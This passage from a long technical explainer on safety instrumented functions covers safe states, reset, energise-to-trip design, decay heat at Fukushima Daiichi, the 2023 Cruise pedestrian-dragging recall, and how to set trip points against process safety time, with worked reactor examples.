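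Marszal's reference can keep the target linked to the rate, as long as someone updates it. For the heater, it would have been more useful to list the source of demand, a filter that needs cleaning every three months, in the maintenance schedule as well as the hazard report. The people who cut the cleaning could then have seen that the safety target depended on it, without waiting five years for the trips to accumulate.

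## The safe state

When a demand occurs, the function has to bring the process to a state in which the hazardous event will not happen. The 2003 text of IEC 61511-1, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009), defines this safe state only as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. These definitions give an engineer almost nothing to write in the specification. The 2016 edition, as Ed Marszal reads it aloud in a Kenexis podcast, requires each function to have a defined safe state in which the process is stable and the specified hazardous event "has been avoided or sufficiently mitigated".

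The reactor is in its safe state when the reaction has stopped and the vessel is intact. Opening the injection valve is only a means of reaching that state, because if the agent tank is empty, the vessel will still rupture even with the valve fully open. The safe state also differs from normal operation. With the figures used so far, the temperature would level off at about 159 °C, far above the usual 120 °C but still 21 degrees below the point of rupture.

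### Stable, and safe from one event

A short-lived state may not be stable enough. Suppose the agent stops working after six hours and the reaction can then restart. At 159 °C, the vessel is safe only if someone restores the cooling or empties the vessel within that time, so the specification has to include this step. According to a note in the 2003 text, a process may pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one, and some safe states last only while the process is under continuous control.

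The definition also refers to one specified event. If a second function protects the reactor from high pressure by opening a vent, the vessel is safe from bursting, but the vent may release a harmful vapour. The hazard analysis has to treat that release as a separate event.

"Sufficiently mitigated" applies to functions that act after the event has begun. If a gas pipe leaks and a function closes the valves at both ends, the gas already between them can still escape. Whether this is good enough depends on how much gas the pipe holds and who is nearby, so the specification needs a figure, such as a release of no more than 50 kg. The standard's wording doesn't give this figure, so the people who write the specification have to set it.

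Sometimes the process is already safe and the function has to keep it safe. According to IEC (2016), the equipment's task is to "achieve or maintain" a safe state. In the earlier example of the blade under a hinged cover, the system must stop a moving blade and also prevent a stationary one from starting while the cover is up.

### Minimum and sufficient actions

A specification defines the safe state by listing the required state of each final element, such as a valve closed, a pump stopped or a blower running. The 2003 text also calls for criteria of success, such as how tightly a valve must shut, because a valve that closes but still lets fuel through has failed.

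Deciding which positions belong on the list is hard because most of the actions a sensor triggers are unrelated to its hazard. Marszal's test in the Kenexis podcast is "minimum and sufficient", meaning that the function consists of the smallest set of actions that brings the process to a safe state with respect to that hazard.

Marszal's example is a fired heater, a furnace that burns fuel to heat a process fluid. The fuel line has two block valves, one after the other, with a bleed valve between them that vents the trapped gas. To shut down the heater, the system closes both block valves and opens the bleed valve. Closing the block valves cuts off the fuel and is part of the safety function. Marszal leaves the bleed valve out of the function because opening it does not prevent the explosion that the function guards against.

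Counting an action that the safe state doesn't require makes a safety function look less reliable than it is. Suppose a heater's fuel line has a bleed valve and two block valves, either of which can cut off the fuel alone. Each valve fails one time in 100, and the sensor and logic solver together fail one time in 1,000. If the valves fail independently, both block valves fail together one time in 10,000, so the function fails about once in 900 demands. If an engineer adds the bleed valve to the list of actions that must succeed, the calculated figure becomes once in 90. The heater is as safe as before, but the plant might now buy a second bleed valve or test the existing one more often, and neither would reduce the risk of an explosion.

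The effect grows with the number of actions. If each valve fails one time in 100, a function that needs two valves to move will fail on about 2% of demands from valve failures alone. Counting ten more actions that only tidy up the shutdown raises the calculated figure to 11%, which is too high even for SIL 1. Better or duplicated valves can compensate for extra actions, so Marszal goes too far in concluding that a function with more than two or three required actions will never meet its target. An engineer who finds twelve required actions should still check whether all of them are needed to prevent the hazard.

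The opposite mistake is to leave out an action that the function needs. If fresh ingredients keep flowing into the reactor after a pump failure, the agent may not be enough, and the function must also close the feed valve. Leaving that valve out would improve the calculated reliability but make the real function inadequate. An engineer struggling to meet a target has a reason to make this mistake, so the list of actions should come from the hazard analysis before anyone does the calculation.

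The test also depends on naming the event precisely. Suppose gas leaks slowly past both closed block valves into a cold heater over a weekend and explodes when someone relights it. The bleed valve might be essential for preventing that event, as part of a different function.

Marszal calls the other actions additional, auxiliary or sympathetic. The plant still needs these actions in order to come to rest and be ready for a restart. The safety system may carry them out, but according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, they should be separate from the safety functions.

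### When safe states conflict

Functions can also create a hazard together, as when several vessels vent into one flare pipe. Suppose three reactors each vent 40 tonnes of gas an hour into a pipe that can carry 100. Any two can vent at once. If all three do, the pressure in the pipe may prevent one of them from venting, as Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast. That reactor can rupture even though its vent valve has opened as specified.

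A loss of cooling water could overheat all three reactors within minutes, so the three demands are not independent. An analyst who multiplied their rates together would conclude that they almost never coincide, and would badly underestimate the risk.

Emergency storage can fail in a similar way. At an oil production site, crude oil from the wells first enters a separator. If the level in the separator gets too high, a function stops the inflow and diverts the oil to an emergency tank. That is safe until the tank fills, when the system has to shut the wells. Marszal would usually specify a further step like this as a new function with its own logic.

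The standard has a separate item for dangerous combinations of outputs. Suppose the reactor's temperature function injects the agent while the pressure function opens the vent, and the escaping gas carries the agent out before it can stop the reaction. Each action is right for its own hazard, so engineers would have to decide which takes priority. To find these cases, Marszal suggests in another Kenexis episode that the hazard team go through the outputs one by one, asking what each action does to the process and whether it would make another action dangerous.

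A fault in the safety system could also produce a dangerous combination without a demand. If that combination could directly cause a hazardous event, the 2003 text recommends treating the detection of such faults as a continuous-mode function.

### Reset

After a trip, the measurement that caused it usually returns to normal. For example, when high temperature shuts off the fuel to a heater, the heater cools and the reading falls below the trip point within minutes. If the fuel valves then reopened by themselves, gas would flow into a furnace with no flame. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint therefore requires the system to hold the process in the safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless the specification directs otherwise. Engineers call this latching. It gives operators time to find out what happened and check that a restart is safe.

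The same rule applies when the safety system restarts after losing power. The application program must keep the outputs in the safe state until a reset, unless the specification directs otherwise, a requirement Marszal reads out in a Kenexis episode on software.

The 2016 edition calls for reset requirements for each function, which Marszal considers the wrong level. In another Kenexis episode, he describes a function with two essential outputs and ten additional ones. If one button reset the whole function, twelve valves would move to their operating positions at once. Operators normally need to move them one at a time, in the restart procedure's order, so he would specify a reset for each final element.

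The reset can be a button on a control room screen or a switch beside the equipment. Some solenoid valves have a mechanical latch that holds them in the tripped position, whatever the electrical signal, until someone lifts the latch by hand. A reset at the valve makes someone look at the equipment, but it also sends them to the most dangerous part of the plant. Marszal leans towards the control room for this reason.

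A reset from the control room often passes through the ordinary control system, and Kenexis lists resets among the data that this system routinely sends to the safety system. If a fault made the control system send the reset command continuously, a badly designed safety system might restart the process as soon as the temperature fell. One remedy is for the safety system to accept only a new reset command, given after the trip condition has cleared.

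Automatic reset makes sense, according to Marszal, when leaving a final element in its safe position for a long time could create a new hazard. Marszal gives no example, but a separator is one. If its liquid level falls too low, gas can escape through the liquid outlet into equipment that cannot withstand the pressure, so a function closes the outlet. Liquid keeps arriving, however, and the separator eventually overflows if the outlet stays shut. Reopening the outlet automatically when the level returns to normal prevents the overflow without letting gas escape.

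### Manual shutdown

The manual shutdown that the standard requires must work independently of the logic solver, because anything that disables the logic solver would also disable a stop button that worked through it. Kenexis (2025) traces manual shutdown to the "scram", the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and to a possibly apocryphal story from the Manhattan Project. The podcast also repeats a second-hand story that a malfunctioning toilet led to the rule about independence.

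If an operator saw the reactor's temperature reading pass 150 °C with the injection valve still shut, they would have about seven minutes in which opening the valve could still save the vessel. The manual shutdown button would help if the thermometer or the logic solver had failed, but not if the valve had rusted shut, because the automatic and manual commands both operate the same valve. A manual shutdown also covers dangers that no sensor measures, such as a leak that an operator notices while walking through the plant.

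### Faults in the safety system itself

An automatic check or a proof test sometimes finds a dangerous fault in the safety system while the process is running normally. Tripping immediately puts the process in its safe state but stops production, and an unnecessary shutdown can create its own risks. Continuing to run leaves the plant with less protection than its owner has assumed.

Clause 11.3 governs this choice. The 2016 wording, which Marszal reads out in a Kenexis episode, requires the plant to take "compensating measures" to maintain safe operation. If it cannot operate safely, it must take a specified action to achieve or maintain a safe state. Marszal adds that an owner may always choose to shut down, even if compensating measures would work, and that many plants prefer to do so.

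He believes the short 2016 version conveys the same information as the two pages it replaced. The older text is more explicit about what an owner may do:

| Where the dangerous fault is | What the 2003 text allows |
|---|---|
| A subsystem that can tolerate one fault | Take the specified action, or keep running during the repair |
| A subsystem with no redundancy, demand mode | Take the specified action, or keep running during the repair with temporary measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the safety system did |
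| A subsystem with no redundancy, continuous mode | Take the specified action before the hazardous event could occur |

An owner who keeps the process running must finish the repair within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. If the repair isn't finished by then, the owner must take the specified action.

Redundant devices make it easier to keep operating when a device fails. Suppose the reactor has three thermometers in a two-out-of-three arrangement, each with a 1% chance of missing a high temperature, and an automatic check finds one of them broken. The logic solver can ignore the broken one and open the valve when either of the others reads 150 °C. If failures are independent, the chance that the thermometers miss a high temperature is then 0.01%, compared with 0.03% when all three were in use, but one false reading can now trip the reactor. If the logic solver still required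 two high readings, both remaining thermometers would have to work, and the chance of a miss would be 2%.

*Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety*, an article from the consultancy Risknowlogy, describes the same change from two-out-of-three to one-out-of-two voting. It adds that the system should go to the safe state if losing another device would breach the integrity target. Marszal also accepts running on one device of a pair after the other has failed. He has very rarely heard of plants temporarily borrowing a measurement or a valve from the ordinary control system.

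Without redundancy, a person may have to do the function's job. According to Marszal's Kenexis episode, the plant must decide beforehand which other measurement to watch, who will watch it, at what value to act, who will then do what, and how they will communicate. The person watching should have no other duties. The value for acting should be further from danger than the automatic trip point, because people react more slowly. On the reactor, acting at 135 °C instead of 150 °C would give the operator twelve minutes instead of seven. If nobody could respond in time, Marszal would shut down the process.

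A person probably cannot meet the 2003 requirement to reduce the risk as much as the missing function did. Suppose the reactor's function normally fails once in 1,000 demands and the person watching fails once in ten. The pump has a 0.08% chance of failing during a 72-hour repair, so the chance of a rupture in that time is about 0.008%. In normal operation, the reactor takes about ten months to accumulate that much risk. An owner might accept this once, but not every few months. The same person would be an adequate substitute for a function that only has to work nine times in ten.

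Under the same clause, an alarm counts as part of the safety system if a compensating measure depends on an operator taking a specific action in response to it, such as closing a valve. This requirement puzzled even some of the people who worked on the standard. Marszal recalls that he and his colleagues could not think of an example while writing certification exams. A faulty sensor normally leads the operator to call maintenance, which does nothing to the process. Years later he thought of the sulphur recovery unit described earlier, where the response to a broken temperature sensor is to cut off the pure oxygen and continue on air. If an operator has to close the oxygen valve, only the fault alarm prompts the protective action, so the alarm has to be as independent of the control system as the sensor it replaces.

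The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows an alarm that only leads to a call to maintenance to be part of the ordinary control system, but technicians still have to test it, which is easy to neglect. According to Kenexis, plants sometimes take credit for automatic checks in their reliability calculations without implementing them. A calculation may then assume that someone will repair a broken thermometer within three days, when nobody will know it is broken until the next proof test.

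## Processes with no passive safe state

A plant owner who finds a fault in the safety system can always shut the process down, but this helps only if the process is safe once it has stopped. A fired heater is an easy case. When its fuel valves close, the flame goes out and the furnace stays cold even if the power fails and everyone goes home. This is a passive safe state, one that persists without power, control or further action. Other processes are harder to make safe, either because they need power to get there or because they need constant attention to stay there. There are three cases:

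- Removing power is enough. Springs close the heater's fuel valves when the electricity or compressed air fails.
- Reaching safety takes power. A firewater pump protects nothing until a motor or engine drives it.
- Staying safe takes continuous action. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Stopping an AI agent in mid-task can raise a similar problem.

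The last two can occur together or separately. If the example reactor's injection valve needs compressed air to open, the function needs power only for a moment, and losing the air afterwards does no harm. A backup coolant pump needs power both to start and to keep running.

### De-energise-to-trip and energise-to-trip

Most safety functions act when power is lost. On the reactor, compressed air could hold the injection valve shut against a spring that pushes it open. To trip, the logic solver cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, which releases the air so that the spring opens the injection valve. A cut cable or a failed compressor would also open it. Engineers call this arrangement de-energise-to-trip. In the opposite arrangement, energise-to-trip, the spring holds the valve shut and the system has to supply air to open it. A cut cable then leaves the reactor unprotected, with no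 outward sign of the fault.

People often call the first arrangement "fail safe". In a Kenexis podcast, Ed Marszal objects that the phrase is "not an engineering specification", because a valve with a spring can still stick. The spring protects only against loss of power.

Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists the advantages of de-energise-to-trip, including fewer dangerous failure modes and simpler reliability calculations. It adds that the design should depend on the required action, and some actions, such as pumping, need energy. Designers also choose energise-to-trip where a false trip would do serious damage, as with the valve that rapidly depressurises a hydrocracker, a high-pressure reactor in an oil refinery.

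IEC 61511 requires each function to be specified as de-energise-to-trip or energise-to-trip. Marszal thinks this is a mistake, because one function can mix the two arrangements. For example, a solenoid valve may send air to the main valve when it loses current. A cut cable then trips the function, but only if there is air to move the main valve. If the specification describes the whole function as "energise-to-trip", a reader can't tell that losing air is dangerous but losing electricity is not.

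Loss of power can also cause the demand. Suppose power loss causes one in five of the reactor's pump failures, and the injection valve needs the same power supply to open. Suppose also that the rest of the function fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Injection valve | Function fails | Expected ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Opens on loss of power | 1 in 1,000 demands | one in 10,000 years |
| Needs power, no backup | 1 in 5 demands | one in 50 years |
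| Needs power, with a backup that fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 330 demands | one in 3,300 years |

Calculating the second row from the valve's failure rate alone would give the answer in the first row. Marszal says in another Kenexis episode that the power supply is part of the function in an energise-to-trip design, so the reliability calculation has to include it.

### The extra duties of energise-to-trip

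Both editions of the process standard, IEC (2003) and IEC (2016), set extra requirements for equipment that does not go to its safe state when it loses power. The table compares clause 11.2.11 in the two editions.

| | 2003 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies covered | Power | Electricity, air, hydraulic pressure and other utilities |
| Broken circuit | Detect | Detect and raise an alarm |
| Lost supply | Detect | Detect and raise an alarm |
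| Backup supply | Mandatory | Suggested in a note |

To detect a broken circuit, the system constantly sends a current through it that is too weak to move the valve. If a wire comes loose, the current stops and an alarm sounds. Air and hydraulic lines are easier to monitor in one respect, because a leak lowers the pressure. But the section of pipe that fills only during a trip is normally empty, so a hole there goes unnoticed. Marszal's remedy is to keep that section slightly pressurized, though he considers this very hard to do.

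He says that the committee dropped the mandatory backup because users did not want it, and that the change arguably made the standard a little less safe. Kenexis still recommends a backup wherever possible. But the change may be smaller than he suggests, because clause 11.6.2 of the 2016 edition still requires energise-to-trip circuits to have "means to ensure circuit and power supply integrity". An alarm can detect a lost supply but can hardly ensure that the supply stays available, so an owner with no backup would need some other argument. The note to that clause doesn't make clear whether a backup is needed, since its only example is the monitoring current.

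An alarm is a weak substitute if the demand may follow quickly. After a power cut that stopped the reactor's pump, the thermometer would read 150 °C within twelve minutes, and someone would have to open the valve within the next seven. Shutting down may not be possible either, as Marszal observes, if the plant has lost the power to move its valves. The 2016 edition also warns that losing one supply is likely to disable several functions at once.

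For control circuits, Marszal describes backup batteries that commonly last 8 or 24 hours. An important air-driven valve can have a local reservoir that holds enough air to move it three times, with a check valve to stop the air from escaping into the failed supply line. A very large motor-driven valve is harder to back up because it may need a second high-power cable from another source. In that case he accepts an alarm and temporary measures that bring the process to safety some other way instead.

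### Decay heat at Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds but continues to produce heat. Splitting uranium atoms leaves unstable fragments, and these go on decaying whatever the control rods do. The Way–Wigner formula, a common approximation, gives this decay heat as a share of full power:

share = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. The table applies the formula to a reactor that has run for a year at 2,381 megawatts of heat, the rating of Units 2 and 3 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

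| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 152 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 26 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 11 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 6 MW |
| 1 month | 0.14% | 3 MW |
| 1 year | 0.03% | 0.6 MW |

More detailed calculations give somewhat higher values for the first hours. The heat falls quickly at first, then very slowly. After a day, it could still boil away about 18 tonnes of water an hour.

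Units 1, 2 and 3 were running on 11 March 2011 when a major earthquake struck. The control rods went in automatically and stopped the chain reactions. In reactors of this type, a loss of power also drives the rods in, so the shutdown function was de-energise-to-trip. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but diesel generators started and supplied the cooling systems.

About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site. Only one of the site's thirteen emergency diesel generators, at Unit 6, could still supply power. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once. Unit 3 still had batteries, and pumps driven by the reactor's steam cooled it for about a day and a half. A similar pump at Unit 2 happened to keep running without its control power for almost three days, but the cores of all three units melted.

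If the specified safe state had been "control rods inserted", the shutdown would have counted as a complete success in all three units. A safe state of "fuel covered with water, with enough cooling to remove the decay heat" is closer to what the plant needed, and to write it, engineers would have had to ask how long the cooling must last and what would power it.

Unit 1 also had a cooling system that could work without pumps. Steam rose into tubes inside a tank of water, condensed there and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The steam pipes had isolation valves, which a separate safety function closed if a pipe burst. Its designers made it close them on loss of control power too, so that a dead circuit could not leave a burst pipe open. When the flood cut the control power, the logic signalled the valves to close. It is uncertain how far they moved, because their motors were also losing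 power, and operators had already closed one valve minutes earlier to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. Even so, the closed position that protects against a leak also prevents the system from removing heat. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a note that a safe state for one function may make another hazardous event more likely.

### Automated driving and the minimal risk condition

A driverless car at full speed can't simply switch off, because something has to steer and brake until it stops. The car aims for a stopped state that the industry calls a minimal risk condition. A parked car needs no power to stay parked, but some risk remains because other traffic can still hit it and it may be blocking an ambulance.

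The American company Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and defined five "degraded states" for a car with a malfunction. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with the California Public Utilities Commission that reproduces them:

| State | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Works normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
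| 3 | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Slows gradually on its backup system while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Stops quickly in its lane |

The states are ranked by how much driving ability the car has left, but the best place to stop also depends on what is happening around it. After a collision, a separate part of the software chose the response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would in many cases pull over out of traffic and in others stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, the point of impact and how severe the collision seemed.

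On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. In an appendix to the report Cruise filed, the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what followed. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
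| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state, and it begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent attributes this second movement to the software having classified the impact as a side impact. Just before contact, the laser sensors that track objects detected little of her except a raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but it kept going because an error in its map had mislabelled the lane's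 edge. It finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others. The software never tracked her under the car after the impact.

Exponent thinks the initial impact may have been unavoidable, even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But it writes that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating, as the car did when it dragged the pedestrian. Cruise commissioned the analysis, and Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. However, the main findings are unfavorable to Cruise, and the sequence of events comes from recorded video and sensor data.

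Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless units. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven more than five million miles by the time of the accident. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 5% to 40%, so the estimate is plausible, though it rests on Cruise's own driving records and simulations. Such collisions are rare because the circumstances are rare, which is little evidence of how the software performs in them. A person lying low in front of the car could trigger the same wrong choice again. Under the process standards this is a systematic failure, and a second computer running the same program would not have helped.

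Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this case. Requiring the car to always stay put would also be wrong sometimes, such as on a railway crossing. The specification must therefore state what the car has to confirm before it moves, and what it should do if it can't confirm it.

### What the specification must add

For a process without a passive safe state, the specification needs to state how long the safe state must last. The 2016 edition requires the safe state to be stable but does not require a duration. Its list of requirements does include a time in the item about surviving a major accident, for example how long a valve must remain operational in a fire.

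If there are intermediate safe states, the specification must also define each one and the condition for leaving it. The Cruise car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. A specification that treated "stopped after a collision" as a separate state would have had to include the condition for leaving it.

The example reactor needs something similar if its agent works for only six hours. Suppose a backup coolant pump starts when the agent goes in, and the contents can no longer react after 72 hours of cooling. The specification might set out the stages as follows.

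| State | How long it can or must last | Condition for moving on | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has stopped the reaction, vessel at about 159 °C | At most 6 hours | Backup pump is running and the temperature is falling | Repair the pump or empty the vessel within the 6 hours |
| Backup pump is cooling the vessel | 72 hours from injection | Samples show that the contents can no longer react | Start another pump or empty the vessel before the reaction restarts |
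| Contents cold and inert | Indefinitely | None | No action |

Only the last state is passive. The second brings in a kind of failure that the specification has not yet had to cover, because a pump can start correctly and break down on the second day. The period for which equipment must keep working is its mission time. If q is the chance that the pump fails to start, λ its failure rate while running and t the mission time, then

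probability of failure = 1 − (1 − q) × e^(−λt)

Suppose the pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and, while running, fails on average once every 10,000 hours.

| Mission time | Chance of failing the mission | Share due to failure while running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.11% | 9% |
| 10 hours | 0.20% | 50% |
| 72 hours | 0.82% | 88% |
| 30 days | 7.0% | 99% |

Quoting only the chance of a failed start makes the 72-hour mission look eight times as reliable as it is. The difference is even larger in practice, because the six-hour grace period may let operators repair a pump that fails to start, while a pump that stops on the second day may leave them less time.

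Ordinary tests reveal little about running failures. If technicians run the pump for ten minutes every month, it accumulates two hours a year. At that rate, they would expect to see one running failure every 5,000 years, so the estimate of λ has to come from similar pumps in regular use or from much longer tests.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is reasonable for random breakdowns but not for supplies that run out. A diesel pump with 24 hours of fuel will fail during a 72-hour mission unless someone refuels it, and an eight-hour battery will fail unless someone recharges or replaces it. The specification therefore has to include the fuel, the water and the people who deliver them.

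The backup pump doesn't fit neatly into either demand mode or continuous mode, because it waits for a demand and then has to keep the process safe for three days. Two separate requirements seem clearest, one for the probability that the pump fails to start and another for its failure rate over a stated mission time.

### Redundancy, fallback and redesign

The most direct remedy is to add equipment. If the reactor had two backup pumps that failed independently, and either could cool it alone, both would fail in about one 72-hour mission in 15,000. If 5% of each pump's failures had a cause that disabled both, the figure would be about one in 2,100. Shared causes would then account for nearly all of the risk, so a third identical pump would make little difference. Fukushima Daiichi had many generators, but one flood could reach most of them or the switchgear they depended on. Spare equipment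 protects against such an event only if it differs in location, power source or design.

Fallback to reduced operation suits processes that can't stop at once. A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine continues on the other to a diversion airport, and regulators approve operators for a stated maximum diversion time, such as 180 minutes. The specification therefore includes the duration, and someone has to justify one engine's reliability over that time. Cruise's degraded states followed the same idea. The weakness of fallback is that the system has to assess its own condition and surroundings correctly after something has already gone wrong. In October 2023, the Cruise car could still drive, but its system had the wrong location for the pedestrian.

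A redesign can sometimes create a passive safe state. If the reactor's operators added one ingredient gradually instead of all at once, the vessel would never hold much unreacted material. A feed valve that springs shut on loss of power could then stop most of the heat generation. The batch would take longer, and the design works only if each portion reacts soon after it enters. Otherwise the ingredient builds up and continues to react and release heat after the valve closes.

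Designers cannot eliminate decay heat, but they can choose what carries it away. In Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which has several units in operation, natural circulation carries heat from the core, and water from a tank on the roof runs down over the steel containment and evaporates. The system can cool the reactor for 72 hours without pumps, diesel generators or operator action, after which someone has to refill the tank.

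## Trip point and response time

A safety instrumented function fails if it reaches the safe state too late. The trip point is the measured value at which the function must act, and the response time is how long its equipment takes from when that value is reached until the final element completes its action. The two must be set together because slower equipment needs an earlier trip.

According to the 2003 guidance reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the trip point must lie outside the normal operating range and below the value that causes the hazardous condition. It must also allow for the system's response and the accuracy of the measurement, so the people who choose it have to discuss it with the equipment designers.

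### Process safety time

IEC 61511 relates both the trip point and the response time to the process safety time, which is the time from the initiating failure to the hazardous event if the safety instrumented function does not act. According to a note to the definition, this time is a property of the process only, so a faster valve does not change it. For the reactor it is 21 minutes, because the temperature starts to rise one minute after the failure and then takes 20 minutes to climb from 120 °C to 180 °C at 3 °C a minute.

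Clause 10.3.2 requires a response time that brings the process to a safe state "within the process safety time". Most of the reactor's 21-minute process safety time is unavailable to its equipment, though an engineer could easily read the clause as allowing the equipment all of it.

| Minutes after pump failure | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pump stops |
| 1 | The temperature starts to rise |
| 11 | The vessel reaches 150 °C |
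| 12 | The thermometer reads 150 °C and the function trips |
| 19 | Last moment at which the agent can enter and still work |
| 21 | The vessel ruptures |

The function has nothing to act on for the first 12 of the 21 minutes, which leaves 9. The agent takes 2 minutes to halt the rise, so the equipment has 7 minutes to respond.

In *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, Charlie Gould (2025), a process engineer at the contractor Fluor, divides the process safety time into the time to trip and the available response time, here 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Gould calls the process safety time by itself "not particularly useful" for design. The same vessel also has a different process safety time when a pump stops suddenly than when a controller slowly reduces the coolant. According to *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, the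 system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions.

Sometimes nobody can identify the starting moment, for example when scale builds up in the coolant line over several months. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) therefore measures process safety time from the trip point, and explains that this departs from the usual meaning. Cenosco's *Verifying SIF Response Time*, part of a handbook for safety software, also defines process safety time from the trip setting. The software adds up the slowest sensor, logic solver and final element times and shows a green check mark if the total is below the process safety time.

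Confusing the two meanings could be fatal. If a hazard analyst reported 21 minutes for the reactor and an engineer entered that figure into the software, the software would approve equipment that took 20 minutes to respond. The valve would finish opening at minute 32, eleven minutes after the rupture.

### Maximum equipment response time

The committee that maintains IEC 61511 has been working on a new term, which Ed Marszal called "maximum equipment response time" (MERT) in a January 2025 episode of the Kenexis podcast. His example is also a reactor that loses its coolant. In it, MERT runs from when the thermowell, the metal sleeve around the temperature sensor, is hot enough to trip the function until the vessel ruptures.

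On the example reactor, this gives 9 minutes, which is still too long. Equipment that took 8 minutes would meet the limit, but the agent would enter at minute 20, and the vessel would rupture before the agent could take effect. Marszal says the limit should account for the dynamics of the process, though his example subtracts only the delays before the trip. For the term to mean what its name suggests, the final definition also has to subtract the time the process needs to respond to the valve.

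The published standard has not adopted the term, since the bundle that IEC began selling in February 2026 contains only the existing text. Marszal hoped for a new edition in 2026, but IEC's catalogue lists a stability date of 2028 for *Corrigendum 1* (2016), a correction to Part 1. A stability date is the date until which an IEC committee intends to leave a text unchanged. Later Kenexis episodes describe the revision as still under way.

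The name varies too. Kenexis' webinar advertisement, *Determining Process Safety Time (now MERT) Focus on Fired Heater Applications*, expands MERT as "maximum event response time". Marszal also expects the standard to keep the old term because so many people use it, although the requirement itself would refer to MERT. For now, anyone who writes a time limit into a specification should state when the clock starts and stops.

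### The trip point on the reactor

Suppose the equipment takes r minutes to respond. When the thermometer reads the trip point T, the vessel is already 3 °C hotter, because the reading is a minute behind. The temperature rises by another 3r °C while the equipment acts and by 6 °C more before the agent halts it. The peak has to stay below 180 °C:

T + 3 + 3r + 6 < 180, so T < 171 − 3r

A thermometer that reads 2 °C too low would trip the function 2 °C too late, so the engineers subtract that error as well:

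T < 169 − 3r

At a trip point of 150 °C, the equipment has up to 6 minutes 20 seconds to respond. The 2 °C sensor error reduces the original 7 minutes by 40 seconds.

Normal operation sets the lower bound on the trip point. Suppose a healthy batch can reach 135 °C. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too high, any trip point of 137 °C or below could cause false trips. The trip point must therefore be above 137 °C and no higher than about 168 °C if the equipment responds in 10 seconds, and no trip point is suitable if it takes 10 minutes 40 seconds.

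Other devices also need set points in the same range. The operator's alarm, set at 135 °C in earlier calculations, would now sound during normal batches. Moving it to 140 °C would prevent that, but would cut the operator's time to restore cooling before the trip from 5 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds.

The end point of 180 °C is also a choice. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine that published Gould's article, describes the unsafe condition as typically the system's design limit, which would normally lie below the point of rupture. A plant that used a design limit of 170 °C for the reactor would have to lower every maximum trip point by 10 °C, but it would gain a margin against errors in the calculation.

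### When the temperature rise accelerates

A steady rise is an optimistic assumption, because a real runaway reaction accelerates. Suppose the temperature starts to rise at 0.7 °C a minute and the rate doubles with every 10 °C, a common rule of thumb for chemical reactions. The vessel still ruptures 21 minutes after the pump fails, but it warms slowly for most of that time and does not reach 150 °C until almost minute 19. The thermometer reads 150 °C a minute later, 73 seconds before the rupture. The agent needs 2 minutes, so a function that worked with time to spare under a steady rise would fail on every demand.

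The table compares the highest usable trip points. Both columns include the sensor error, and the second assumes that the temperature rise keeps accelerating until the agent stops it.

| Response time of the equipment | Steady rise | Accelerating rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 168 °C | 143 °C |
| 32 seconds | 167 °C | 142 °C |
| 2 minutes | 163 °C | 137 °C |
| 6 minutes 20 seconds | 150 °C | none above the normal range |

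The process safety time is the same in both columns, so an engineer cannot use it to choose the trip point. The choice depends on the shape of the curve near the end, which is the hardest part to predict.

The Kenexis webinar page argues that instrument engineers often have to supply this information, although calculating it requires a dynamic mass and energy balance, which most process engineers cannot do. Some give answers to a tenth of a second, based on assumptions that could make those answers wrong by orders of magnitude. Marszal proposes using judgement to set limits in the form "not to exceed". For the reactor, "not to exceed 30 seconds" would be more useful than "6 minutes 20 seconds", because ordinary equipment can meet that limit and, with a trip point of 140 °C, it would protect the vessel on either curve.

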